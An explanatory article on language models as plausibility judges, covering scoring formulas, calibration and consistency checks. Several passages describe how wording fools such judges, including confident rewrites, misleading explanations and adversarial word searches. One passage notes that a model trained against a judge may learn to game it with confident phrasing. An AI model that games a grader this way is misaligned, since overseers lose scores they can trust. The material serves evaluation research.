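# Language models as judges of sentence plausibility: how they check consistency and how wording can fool them

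## What is a plausibility judge, and how can it check consistency?

A plausibility judge is a language model that scores how reasonable a statement is. It takes one or more sentences and returns a number that is high for "she drank a cup of tea" and low for "she drank a cup of gravel". People can use the number to screen text for blunders, compare a claim with evidence, or look for statements that are inconsistent with each other. The method needs little human labour because the model has already learned most of what it uses from ordinary writing. Its main weakness is that learning from writing also makes the model sensitive to wording, so rephrasing a statement can raise its score without adding content.

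### What a language model picks up from text

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text before it. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, and a word like "wasn't" very little. Many plausibility scores are calculated from a number that combines the probabilities of all the tokens in a sentence.

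The probabilities come from pretraining. Developers feed the model billions of tokens of running text, have it predict each one from those before, and adjust its internal numbers after every error. To predict well, the model has to learn many facts from the text, without being given a list of them. Learning that roses, dahlias, and peonies are all flowers helps it finish "With roses, dahlias, and peonies, I was surrounded by", and learning about Virginia Woolf helps it name who wrote *A Room of One's Own*. The model can also learn bias. Jurafsky and Martin give the example "The professor said that", where a model may come to associate professors with men if "he" appears often enough in the training text. Pretraining therefore stores facts about the world together with the habits of writers, and nothing in the procedure separates them.

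### From language model to judge

In AI research, a "judge" is usually a language model used as a grader. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), an evaluation of 21 such judges, describes the practice as relying on a model's ability to mimic a human evaluator. A plausibility judge grades only how reasonable statements are.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) built Vera, a clear early example of a plausibility judge. They further trained T5, a pretrained model, on about seven million short statements. Each statement had a label, a verdict that normally comes from a person and here was either "correct" or "incorrect". Paying people to label seven million statements would have been very expensive, so Liu and colleagues converted existing quiz questions. They combined a question with its right answer to make a correct statement and with a wrong answer to make an incorrect one. They also took statements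 from collections of general knowledge and made false versions by swapping in the wrong subject. Vera gives any new statement a score between 0 and 1 and accepts the statement if its score is above a threshold, which they set at 0.5.

Whatever the threshold, a judge will accept some bad statements or answers. These are false positives, and the false positive rate is the share of bad ones the judge accepts. That rate can be high. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, had 14 models grade answers to questions about pictures. On average, the models rejected only 42.4% of the wrong answers, a false positive rate of nearly 58%. A stricter threshold would lower the rate but also reject more good answers.

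When developers use a judge's scores to train another model, the judge becomes a reward model. Typically, people compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, and training then pushes the model towards the kind they chose. The label marks the better of the two responses, which may still be false. Jurafsky and Martin reprint an example in which someone asks whether ketchup counts as a smoothie. The rejected response is just "Yes", and the chosen one makes the false claim that Americans call all bottled foods smoothies.

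### Probable, plausible, consistent, true

Four properties of a statement are easy to confuse, and much of the difficulty with plausibility judges comes from measuring one when we mean to measure another.

A sentence can be *probable as text*, meaning that a language model assigns its words a high probability, without being plausible. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) compared "the car was given a parking ticket by the brake" with the same sentence ending in "explorer". The brake sentence is impossible, while an explorer could in principle write a parking ticket. But the brake sentence is relatively probable as text because brakes are associated with cars. On pairs built this way, every model tested did no better than chance, giving the impossible sentence the higher probability at least half the time.

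*Plausibility* is how reasonable a statement is, given common knowledge and any context supplied. A plausible statement can still be improbable as text. The thesis *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) gives the example of "a person breathing", which is more plausible than "a person dying" because people breathe all the time and die once. Yet "a person dying" appears more often in writing, because people rarely report breathing. Researchers call this gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them *reporting bias*.

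A set of statements is *consistent* if all of them can be true together. "Rex the dog speaks fluent English" is consistent with "All dogs speak English fluently", even though both statements are implausible and false.

*Truth* depends on how things are, not on what people expect. Venus takes longer to turn once on its axis than to travel once round the Sun, though this sounds like a mistake to most people who know only that a day is shorter than a year. A false claim can also sound reasonable, such as "Maribor is the capital of Slovenia". Maribor is a large Slovenian city, but the capital is Ljubljana. Liu and colleagues put encyclopaedic facts like these outside Vera's scope because common knowledge is not enough to verify them.

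Two true statements can never contradict each other, so a real contradiction proves that at least one statement in the set is false, though not which one. Consistent statements can still be false, as in a careful lie or a novel.

### Three things to check a statement against

Checking consistency means asking what a statement has to be consistent *with*, and there are three common answers.

A plausibility judge can check a sentence against common knowledge, among other things. In February 2023, ChatGPT reportedly wrote that a marble would sink to the bottom of a bowl of mercury because it is much less dense than mercury. Most people know that things less dense than a liquid float in it, and Liu and colleagues use the mistake to show what Vera is for. Vera relies entirely on what training stored in its internal numbers and looks nothing up. This suits common sense, because few documents spell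 out that a particular marble floats in a particular bowl.

A judge can also check a claim against evidence that someone supplies. In *Towards Few-Shot Fact-Checking via Perplexity*, Lee, Bang and colleagues (2021) placed a passage of evidence before a claim and measured how unexpected the claim's words were in that context. One reason they supplied evidence was that their model, GPT-2, came out before COVID-19 existed, so it could not have learned about the disease in pretraining. They labelled claims "Supported" or "Unsupported". A true claim can be Unsupported, because that label covers claims that the evidence neither supports nor refutes as well as claims that it refutes.

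The remaining check compares a statement with others from the same speaker, document or AI system, so the judge needs no outside standard. In *Finding Contradictions in Text*, de Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning (2008) suggested applying such a check to political debates, to show voters the topics on which candidates conflict. They counted two sentences as contradictory when both are extremely unlikely to be true at once, because the strict definition, which requires that no possible world make both true, is too narrow for this purpose. For example, "Sally sold a boat to John" and "John sold a boat to Sally" could both be true if each sold the other a boat, but most readers who saw them in reports of one sale would conclude that somebody had mixed up the names.

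Under the looser definition, sentences contradict each other only if they concern the same event. A report that Kennedy died in Texas conflicts with one that his murder took place in Washington, because he was assassinated only once. But two reports of attacks on Iraqi convoys that give different death tolls may describe separate attacks. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how often such events happen, and the sentences don't contain that information.

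### The museum on Monday

An invented example shows how a plausibility score can do this work. Take two sentences:

> The museum is closed on Mondays. Anna toured the museum on Monday at noon.

Each sentence is unremarkable alone, since many museums close on Mondays and people tour museums at noon. Together they make an odd passage, less plausible than either sentence by itself, and the judge's score should reflect that. But even a harmless extra sentence may lower the score a little, because two claims have more ways to be wrong than one claim does. It is therefore fairer to compare the passage with a version in which Anna visits on Tuesday. If the Monday version scores clearly lower, the drop comes from the clash between the sentences and not from the passage's length or subject.

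The Monday passage is not strictly a contradiction, since Anna might be a donor on a private tour, or the curator's sister. *A model of plausibility*, by the cognitive scientists Connell and Keane (2006), gives an account of human judgement that explains why it still reads like one. On this account, a person first makes the inferences that link the parts of a scenario, then assesses how well the result fits past experience. "The balloon landed on the pin and burst" is plausible because readers easily infer that the pin burst the balloon, which fits their experience of pins. A scenario is less plausible when it takes a complicated explanation or a lot of conjecture to link its parts. The private tour is such a conjecture, because the reader has to supply it without any mention of it in the text.

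Language models are appealing for this task because older methods relied partly on knowledge that people had to write down by hand. De Marneffe and colleagues' program turned each sentence into a graph of grammatical relations, matched the two graphs word by word, and filtered out pairs that seemed to describe different events. It then looked for signs of conflict such as negation, mismatched numbers, and pairs of opposites from hand-compiled dictionaries. On one development set, about 62% of the pairs it flagged were real contradictions, and it found about 32% of the contradictions in the set. The museum passage would be hard for such a program because it contains no "not", no mismatched numbers, and no pair of opposites unless somebody has listed "closed" and "toured" as one. A system built on formal logic would need somebody to write a rule that visitors do not tour closed museums, along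 with its exceptions.

A pretrained model may already have something that works like the rule. In *Unpredictable But Expected* (2026), every model tested gave plausible sentences higher probability than minimally different implausible ones when no special context came before them. If the scores are already in roughly the right order, people need to supply very little. Lee and colleagues left their model unchanged and used labelled claims, as few as two, only to choose the threshold. However, when *Unpredictable But Expected* tested contexts that made an implausible sentence fitting, so that its probability should have risen, success varied with the model and the kind of context. The museum check also depends on context, since nothing is wrong with Anna's visit unless the sentence about Mondays comes before it.

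### The judge has only the words

A person who doubted Anna's story could call the museum, but the judge has only the passage and what it learned in pretraining. Whoever chooses the words of the passage therefore has some control over the score.

Some of that control is legitimate. If the second sentence became "Anna toured the museum on Monday at noon, on a private visit for donors", the score should rise, because the new words add a fact that removes the conflict. "Anna naturally toured the museum on Monday at noon" adds no new fact, so the score should not change, but a judge may raise it anyway.

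Evidence from related tasks suggests that the worry is reasonable. In *Style over Substance*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite each of 504 research papers in both a confident and a hedged style, with instructions to leave the scientific content alone. Each of the six AI reviewers gave the higher score to the confident version more often than to the hedged one. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted only the confident version for 21.0% of the papers and only the hedged version for 2.8%. Reviewing a paper is a much broader job than scoring a sentence, so these figures don't carry over directly, but the mechanism would be the same.

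Cai and colleagues found a similar effect in their picture questions. When a plausible-sounding explanation accompanied a wrong answer, the judges' average rejection rate fell from 42.4% to 29.7%, although the picture and the answer had not changed. The judges also rejected fewer correct answers, so on average the explanations made them more lenient toward right and wrong answers alike and did not clearly reduce their ability to tell the two apart. The judges still accepted more wrong answers, which matters to anyone relying on them to catch errors.

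Wording can fool a judge even when no writer intends to deceive it. When the judge serves as a reward model, another AI system writes the text, and training reinforces whatever raised that system's score. If confident phrasing raises the score more easily than making the facts consistent, training will favour confident phrasing.

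## How does a language model turn a sentence into a score?

There are four common ways to compute a score, and how much a change of wording can move it depends on the method. People can add up the probabilities of the statement's own words, ask the model a yes-or-no question about the statement, ask it for a rating, or train an extra layer that turns the model's internal state into a number. Only the first, called the likelihood method, scores the words themselves. The other methods take the score from what the model computes after reading the statement, so a rare word doesn't lower the score unless it changes that result.

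### Likelihood: how expected the words are

With a left-to-right model such as GPT-2, the probability of a sentence is the product of its token probabilities. The product of many small numbers is inconveniently tiny, so people add logarithms instead, which leaves the ranking of sentences unchanged:

$$\log P(S) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

Here $w_i$ is the $i$-th of the $n$ tokens in the sentence $S$. *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (Kauf, Lenci and colleagues, 2024) uses this sum to compare sentences such as "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny". Both contain the same words, so a difference in score comes mostly from who tutors whom.

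Most comparisons are less tidy. Every extra token multiplies the total by a number below 1, so a longer sentence tends to score lower however reasonable it is. The usual remedy is to divide the sum by $n$. Perplexity is this average with the sign reversed and the logarithm undone:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(S) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\log P(S)\right) = \sqrt[n]{\prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})}}$$

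If the four tokens of a short claim have probabilities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, their product is 0.004. The inverse is 250, and its fourth root, about 4.0, is the perplexity. If a rarer synonym with a probability of 0.01 replaces the third word and the other probabilities stay the same, the perplexity rises to about 7.1. The claim is unchanged, but a judge with a threshold of 5 would accept the first version and reject the second.

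Dividing by length also means that padding a claim with stock phrases can improve its perplexity, even though it lowers the plain sum. For example, suppose the original claim gains a fifth, highly predictable token with a probability of 0.9. The sum of logarithms falls slightly, from −5.52 to −5.63, but the perplexity improves from 4.0 to 3.1. Neither score is always the better choice. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, treated the average as the main way to score multiple-choice answers of different lengths, but found that the plain sum often predicted correctness better on a test of common misconceptions.

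### Taking the wording back out

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, give a formula for why likelihood mixes content with form:

$$P(s) = \sum_{m,\,g} P(s \mid m, g)\, P(g \mid m)\, P(m)$$

The sum runs over the messages $m$ that a speaker might mean by the string $s$, and $g$ records whether the speaker follows the rules of grammar. A string can be probable because people often express its message or because it is a normal way to put that message. GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the correct "The moons emerge", presumably because people rarely discuss several moons. To study grammar, Hu and colleagues compare sentences with nearly the same message. Judging plausibility instead requires comparing sentences that express different messages in nearly the same words. Even then, $P(m)$ is the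 chance that somebody expresses the message, so reporting bias affects the score.

When closely matched sentences are not available, a correction can remove some of the effect of wording. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) describes one that researchers developed to predict how natural a sentence sounds to people, the syntactic log-odds ratio:

$$\mathrm{SLOR}(S) = \frac{\log P_m(S) - \log P_u(S)}{|S|}$$

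$P_m$ is the sentence's probability under the language model, $|S|$ is the sentence length, and $P_u$ is the probability the sentence would have if each word's probability depended only on its overall frequency. In the synonym example, if the rarer word is also ten times less frequent overall, the two changes cancel and the SLOR stays the same. The correction needs word counts, which ideally come from the model's own training text. *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference* (2025) used counts from Wikipedia because the training data of GPT-2 and another model, OPT, was not public.

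Frequency is not the only problem. If a sentence could end in "computer" or "laptop", the two words share the probability that a single word would otherwise have had, so an idea with many synonyms can look less likely than an idea with only one name. *Surface Form Competition* (2021) proposes dividing the probability of an answer $y$ after the question $x$ by its probability after a short neutral prompt from the same domain:

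$$\frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x_{\text{domain}})}$$

The score is the answer's probability given the question, divided by its probability without the question. An answer scores well if the question makes it much more likely. Unusual wording lowers both probabilities, which removes much of the wording's effect on the score.

### Models that read in both directions

Masked language models such as BERT learn by filling in hidden tokens from the text on both sides. They have no left-to-right chain of probabilities to multiply. Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Masked Language Model Scoring*, therefore make one copy of the sentence for each token, hide that token, and add up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to the hidden tokens:

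$$\mathrm{PLL}(S) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(w_i \mid S_{\setminus i}), \qquad \mathrm{PPPL}(S) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\mathrm{PLL}(S)\right)$$

Here $S_{\setminus i}$ is the sentence without its $i$-th token. The first quantity is the pseudo-log-likelihood and the second is the pseudo-perplexity. They are called "pseudo" because multiplying the token probabilities together does not give the probability of the sentence.

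This method can score rare words too highly. BERT splits "souvenir" into "so", "uven" and "ir", and the missing "so" is easy to guess when "uven" and "ir" are visible. Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, tested sentences in which BERT split about a fifth of the words, and the original formula made sentences with more tokens look less surprising on average. They fix this by hiding the later pieces of the same word along with the piece the model has to guess. Splitting also makes models hard to compare. Salazar and colleagues point out that pseudo-perplexities are comparable only between models with the same token vocabulary, though dividing by the number of words instead of tokens reduces the problem.

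### Scoring a claim after its evidence

When Lee and colleagues check a claim against evidence, they compute perplexity over the claim alone. With evidence tokens $e_1, \dots, e_E$ and claim tokens $c_1, \dots, c_C$, the formula is:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(c \mid e) = \sqrt[C]{\prod_{i=1}^{C} \frac{1}{p(c_i \mid e_1, \dots, e_E, c_1, \dots, c_{i-1})}}$$

The evidence affects the probability of every claim token, but the product doesn't include the probabilities of the evidence's own tokens. If it did, a long, awkwardly written passage could affect the score much more than an eight-word claim. The museum check from the previous section can work the same way, with "The museum is closed on Mondays" as the evidence and the sentence about Anna's visit as the claim. However, mentioning Mondays in the evidence may make the word "Monday" more likely in the claim, which would work against the check.

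Lee and colleagues also list GPT-2's perplexities for some claims without evidence. "Washing hands prevents the spread of diseases" has a perplexity of 96.74. Replacing "prevents" with "helps" makes the claim false and, as it should, roughly doubles the perplexity to 201.10. But the true claim that Beyoncé is one of the world's most famous singers has a perplexity of only 23.03, about a quarter of that for the true claim about hand washing. The perplexities of these two true claims therefore differ by a larger factor than those of the true and false claims about hand washing. Lee and colleagues use a single threshold for all claims, so such differences can cause errors.

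### Asking: "Yes" against "No"

The judge can also answer a question. To get scores from GPT-3.5, Liu and colleagues gave it a prompt that asked whether a statement was correct based on commonsense knowledge and requested a yes or no. They then read the logits of the two possible answers. A logit is the raw number that a model computes for a token before converting it to a probability. The score is:

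$$s = \sigma(\ell_{\text{Yes}} - \ell_{\text{No}}) = \frac{p(\text{Yes})}{p(\text{Yes}) + p(\text{No})}, \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.6, "No" has 0.2, and other tokens share the remaining 0.2, the score is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75.

Keeping only the more likely answer would discard most of this information. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, had models judge their own solutions to maths problems and measured how often a correct solution outscored an incorrect one, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50%. For Qwen2.5 on school maths, the figure was 58.2% using only the verdict and 87.3% using the probability. Depending on the model and the set of problems, between 68% and 96% of the scores were within 0.02 of 0 or 1, so differences as small as 0.990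 versus 0.998 can affect the ranking.

Researchers have to decide which tokens count as "Yes" and "No", since a vocabulary may also contain "yes", "YES" and versions with a leading space. Gulati and Wunder found that a careless rule for "No" matched 765 tokens in one model's vocabulary, including "November", although this barely affected the results. The wording of the question can matter much more. Phalod used "True" and "False" and compared a default prompt with one phrased as an audit. With a small Qwen model on the test of misconceptions, a correct answer outscored an incorrect one 62.0% of the time with the audit prompt and 54.8% with the default. When answers were scored by their average log-probability, which needs no such prompt, the figure was 61.1%.

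### Rating: the average over the digits

A rating prompt asks for a number, and the simplest score is whichever number the model finds most likely. But the model gives a probability to every digit, so a judge can use their average. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* takes this approach to rating critiques of arguments in fields such as philosophy. It rescales the probabilities of the digits so that they add up to 1 and computes the expected value:

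$$r = \sum_{k=0}^{9} k\, p(k)$$

A model can score a statement in a single forward pass, which is one run of the text through the model with no written reasoning. Suppose it assigns one statement probabilities of 0.2 for a rating of 6, 0.5 for a 7 and 0.3 for an 8, and assigns another 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. The most likely rating is 7 for both, but the expected values are 7.1 and 6.7.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the average verdict with the most likely one in 120 combinations of judge, prompt and test set. The average was more accurate in 92 of them. Much of the benefit came from breaking ties. When Llama-3.1-8B rated pairs of responses from 1 to 9, its most likely ratings were equal for 35% of the pairs. In those pairs, the response with the higher average rating was the better one 69% of the time.

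Letting the judge reason in writing before it gives a score does not always help. Wang and colleagues found that it narrowed the spread of the ratings and often lowered accuracy. But *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* found that written reasoning reduced the ranking error of Claude Opus 4.8 from 0.065 to 0.050 and that of a smaller Qwen model from 0.108 to 0.100. The two studies used different tasks and models, and the second averaged its reasoning scores over three separate runs, which may have restored some of the lost spread.

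The choice of scale also affects accuracy. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) compared attempts at computing tasks on a 20-level scale, using letters instead of numbers so that each level's probability was easy to extract. Going from one score token to 20 raised accuracy from 73.1% to 77.5%. However, in *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) found that the best range varied by judge and dataset, so a developer has to test the scale on the specific task.

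### A trained output layer

Vera, the plausibility judge from the previous section, does not produce a word or a digit at all. As a model processes text, it builds up a list of numbers for each token, called a hidden state. Vera takes the last hidden state at the marker that ends the statement, $\mathbf{h}$, multiplies each number in it by a learned weight, and adds up the results to get a single logit:

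$$z = \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{h} + b, \qquad s = \sigma(z)$$

Training on labelled statements sets the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$, and for Vera it also adjusts the underlying language model. A logit of 0 gives a score of 0.5 and a logit of 2 gives about 0.88.

Wording can affect the score even though the formula has no term for word frequency or sentence length. Training can use any feature of the hidden state that helps separate the labels, including features of style. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Vera is not very robust to paraphrases and negations.

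Gulati and Wunder tried a version that needs less compute, leaving the language model unchanged and training only a small classifier on its internal activity while it judged. For Llama 3.1 on a set of competition maths problems, the classifier scored a correct solution above an incorrect one 86.5% of the time, compared with 69.6% for the "Yes" probability. When they trained the classifier on school maths instead, its success rate on the competition problems fell to 59.5%. Some other settings changed along with the dataset, but the result suggests that a trained classifier can lose its advantage on unfamiliar material.

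### What each method needs

| Method | What it needs | What enters the score directly |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Probabilities of the statement's own tokens | Word frequency, sentence length, how words split into tokens, number of synonyms |
| Asking | A prompt and the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" | Wording of the question, choice of answer tokens |
| Rating | A prompt with a scale and the probability of each rating | Wording of the question, choice of scale |
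| Trained layer | The model's hidden states and labelled statements | Any feature that training linked to the labels |

The choice between asking the model and measuring likelihood often depends on access to the model's probabilities. Many commercial services reveal them for only the 20 most likely next tokens, or for none. Gulati and Wunder found that 20 were enough for asking, because "Yes" and "No" were nearly always among them. They are not enough for measuring likelihood, which requires the probability of every word in the statement, including unlikely ones.

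If a service doesn't provide probabilities, people can ask the same question many times and count the answers. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* averaged eight ratings from Opus 4.8 for this reason. When the answer is a single token, token probabilities may closely approximate how often each answer appears across repeated runs, according to *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025). Liu and colleagues took one answer each from ChatGPT and GPT-4, scored it 1 or 0, and broke ties with random noise. They warn that this may understate how good those models were.

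### Calibration and temperature

A score of 0.9 looks like a 90% chance of being right, but nothing in the formulas guarantees that. To check, Liu and colleagues sorted statements into ten bins by score and compared the average score in each bin with the share of its statements that were correct. The expected calibration error is the average gap, with larger bins counting for more:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{10} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\, \bigl|\text{share correct in } B_m - \text{mean score in } B_m\bigr|$$

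$|B_m|$ is the number of statements in bin $m$, and $N$ is the total. Vera was overconfident at first, so they applied temperature scaling, which divides the logit by a constant $T$ before the sigmoid:

$$s = \sigma(z / T)$$

They chose the $T$ that gave the smallest error on a separate set of labelled statements. With that $T$, the error was at most 3% on the question-answering benchmarks.

Three statements with logits of 3, 1 and −2 have scores of 0.95, 0.73 and 0.12. With $T = 2$, the scores become 0.82, 0.62 and 0.27. All three move towards 0.5, but their order stays the same and none crosses 0.5. However, a judge with a threshold of 0.9 would accept the first statement before scaling and reject it afterwards. Calibration therefore matters to anyone who reads the score as a probability or sets a threshold in advance, but not to someone who always sends the lowest-scoring 5% of statements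 to a human reviewer. Perplexity is not on a probability scale, and Liu and colleagues used it only for ranking.

Dividing logits by a constant, called the temperature, is guaranteed to preserve the order of statements only when each statement has a single logit. When the rating is an expected value over ten digits, dividing all ten logits by a constant can change which of two statements has the higher rating. Suppose one statement has a probability of 0.55 on 9 and 0.45 on 0, for an expected rating of 4.95, while another has all its probability on 5. A temperature of 0.5 raises the first rating to about 5.4 and leaves the second at 5, which reverses their order.

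Temperature scaling cannot correct for wording either, because it applies the same $T$ to every statement. If a more confident phrasing raises a statement's logit from 1 to 3, the rephrased version still outscores the original at any temperature.

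## Does a probable sentence count as plausible, possible or true?

When one sentence describes an ordinary event and another describes a strange one, the more probable sentence is usually the more plausible. Probability indicates plausibility less reliably when both events are strange, and it is a much less reliable indicator of truth. Most of the evidence concerns raw likelihood, the only score that requires neither a prompt nor labels.

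### Probability against direct questions

Kauf and colleagues tested how well summed log-probabilities agree with human judgement. They used 786 items from earlier studies, each with a plausible sentence and a version that swaps the participants or replaces one noun. People had rated the sentences from 1 to 7. The models were Mistral, Falcon and MPT, each with 7 billion parameters. Each came in a base version, which has had only pretraining, and an instruction-tuned version, which has had further training to follow requests. A model got a pair right if it gave the plausible sentence the higher probability.

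| Example pair | Models correct | People correct |
|---|---|---|
| "The teacher bought the laptop" / "The laptop bought the teacher" | 93–97% | 100% |
| "The actor won the award" / "The actor won the battle" | 91–93% | 99% |
| "The nanny tutored the boy" / "The boy tutored the nanny" | 71–82% | 95% |

The models did worst on sentences like the tutoring pair, where the less plausible event could easily happen.

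Kauf and colleagues also asked the models directly, using four different prompts. Falcon and MPT performed at chance on all four, while Mistral's results depended on the prompt. On the tutoring-type pairs, the instruction-tuned Mistral scored 84% when the prompt showed both sentences and asked which was more plausible, compared with 73% using its log-probabilities. When the prompt defined plausibility and asked for a yes or no on one sentence at a time, it scored 50%, which is chance. Log-probability was therefore more dependable, though not always more accurate. These are small models from 2023, and current ones probably answer such questions much better.

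Instruction tuning did not improve the log-probabilities and sometimes made them worse. On the tutoring-type pairs, Mistral scored 82% before instruction tuning and 73% after. Across the three models, much of the loss came from active sentences ("The nanny tutored the boy") rather than passive ones ("The boy was tutored by the nanny"), although both describe the same event.

The basic result has held up on somewhat newer models. In *Unpredictable But Expected*, versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 passed the same test on sentences about, for example, digging a hole with a shovel or with a fork. But these sentences did not swap who did what to whom, which is where the older models had the most trouble.

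Scoring a whole sentence can hide the effect of context. In another experiment, Kauf and colleagues scored the sentence "The girl had a little beak and a bright yellow tail" after one of two introductions. One said the girl had dressed up as a canary for Halloween, and the other said only that Anna was a very cute child. The costume should make the sentence more probable. When the researchers scored only the word "beak" or its equivalent, the models got this right for 90–99% of the items, but when they scored the whole sentence, the figure fell to 76–84%. Once "beak" has appeared, a model can predict a yellow tail fairly well with or without the costume, so the later words hide some of the difference. For the museum passage, this suggests measuring the probability of "Monday" rather than of the whole sentence about Anna, though that requires knowing in advance which word carries the conflict.

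### Unusual events against impossible ones

In all these pairs the right answer was also the ordinary one, so a model could succeed by recognising what is typical without knowing what is possible. Michaelov and colleagues designed their test to separate the two. They also varied whether the key word was related to the rest of the sentence, because language models tend to give related words higher probabilities. One of their sentences begins "The cure for the disease was discovered by the" and has five possible endings:

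- "doctor" is possible, typical and related to the context.
- "patient" is possible and related, but not typical.
- "guest" is possible, but neither typical nor related.
- "medication" is impossible, but related.
- "stamp" is impossible and unrelated.

They tested dozens of base models on 154 English pairs for each comparison. Here is how often the models gave the possible sentence the higher probability:

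| Possible ending | Impossible ending | Llama 3.1 8B | All models |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | stamp | 100% | 95.5–100% |
| doctor | medication | 98.1% | 85.8–98.1% |
| patient | stamp | 97.4% | 87.1–98.7% |
| patient | medication | 79.4% | 69.0–79.4% |
| guest | stamp | 79.4% | 68.4–84.5% |
| guest | medication | 31.0% | 16.8–42.6% |

The sentence pairs in the bottom row have the same design as the one about a parking ticket from an explorer or a brake. Every model's probabilities were worse than chance at identifying which event in these pairs could happen. On the equivalent Mandarin test of 57 pairs, one of the 25 models scored exactly 50% and the rest scored lower.

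Larger models still had this problem. Michaelov and colleagues tested the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, at different points during training. The models improved on the other comparisons but never scored above chance on this one. Google's Gemma 2 9B scored 16.8%, while the earlier, smaller Gemma 7B scored 41.3%. A likely reason is that related words often appear together in ordinary text, as when people discussing a disease mention medication, so more training can strengthen a model's reliance on relatedness.

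The test covers only one kind of impossibility, in which a lifeless object does something only a living thing can do. Models did better when the possible word was common and worse when the impossible word was common.

A model can fail this test and still have the relevant knowledge. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked for it in the models' hidden states. They took pairs of sentences that differ in category, such as a probable event and an impossible one, and recorded the hidden state $\mathbf{h}$ at the final full stop of each. Averaging the differences over $N$ pairs gives a direction:

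$$\bar{\mathbf{v}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\mathbf{h}(x_i^{+}) - \mathbf{h}(x_i^{-})\right)$$

Here $x_i^{+}$ is the probable sentence of pair $i$ and $x_i^{-}$ is the impossible one. To classify a new pair, they computed $\mathbf{h} \cdot \bar{\mathbf{v}}$ for each sentence and labeled the sentence with the higher value as probable. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, such directions classified pairs at least as well as sentence probability did for every pair of categories they could test on other datasets. This also held for misleading sentences from the collection that supplied Michaelov and colleagues' English test. Results for smaller models were less clear.

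Lepori and colleagues then used both kinds of information from Gemma 2 9B, the model with the lowest score on the guest and medication comparison, to predict how many people would call an event possible. The events included someone staying awake for five hours, five days or five years:

| Staying awake for | People who said "possible" | Predicted from hidden states | Predicted from probability |
|---|---|---|---|
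| 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The predictions from probability barely change as the event goes from routine to impossible. The predictions from the hidden states decrease in the right order, but not by enough. Finding the directions in the hidden states requires sentences with known categories, so this method is less convenient than using raw likelihood.

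Relatedness can also mislead models that answer questions. *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026) had models interpret sentences while working on a second task. With the second task, they more often mistook implausible sentences for plausible ones, especially when the main words suggested an ordinary event, as in "The bartender was blended by the cocktail." A bartender, a cocktail and blending normally go together, but "was" and "by" make the sentence absurd. The models seemed to give those two words too little weight.

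### Keeping the score while the sentence gets worse

Michaelov and colleagues' sentences came from people who had thought about what might mislead a reader, but a computer can find misleading sentences without any such theory. In *Testing the Limits of Natural Language Models for Predicting Human Language Judgments*, Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022) started with eight-word sentences from Reddit and replaced one word at a time. They chose replacements that made the sentence as improbable as possible under one language model while keeping it at least as probable as the original under another. They then asked 100 native English speakers which sentence of a pair they would be more likely to encounter.

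In one case, the search turned "I always cover for him and make excuses" into "We either wish for it or ourselves do". GPT-2 gave the new sentence a slightly higher log-probability (−36.15, up from −36.46), but all ten people who saw the pair chose the original. This is one of the most extreme examples, but people preferred the natural sentences overall, and each of the nine models agreed with them less than half the time. In a comparison of two altered sentences, GPT-2 rated "Anybody can behead a rattles an an antelope" tens of billions of times more probable than "You can reach his stories on an instant", but all ten people chose the second.

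This is the simplest case of wording that fools a judge, because the score is just a probability, with no prompt or training labels to introduce errors. The search has no instructions to deceive anyone, only a rule that the score must not fall. If a score agrees with people on most sentences but not all, a search through enough wordings can find exceptions that ordinary testing may miss. On randomly chosen pairs of Reddit sentences, all nine models predicted people's choices better than chance, including one that was just a table of how often two words appear together. No model did significantly worse than people did at predicting each other.

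Altering these sentences changes their meaning and makes the content worse, but barely changes the score. A flattering rewrite instead raises the score without changing the content. Both exploit the gap between the score and what people think of the sentence. People were asked about encountering the sentence, so the gap here is not simply between frequency and plausibility. "This is why I will never kiss boys" is a reasonable thing to say, yet all ten people thought "This is why I will never understand boys" was likelier, while the model RoBERTa rated the two almost equally. The models were therefore failing at something close to their own task of estimating which text is likely.

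GPT-2 and the other eight models are now old, and these particular sentences may not fool a current model. But researchers can run the same search on any model whose probabilities are available.

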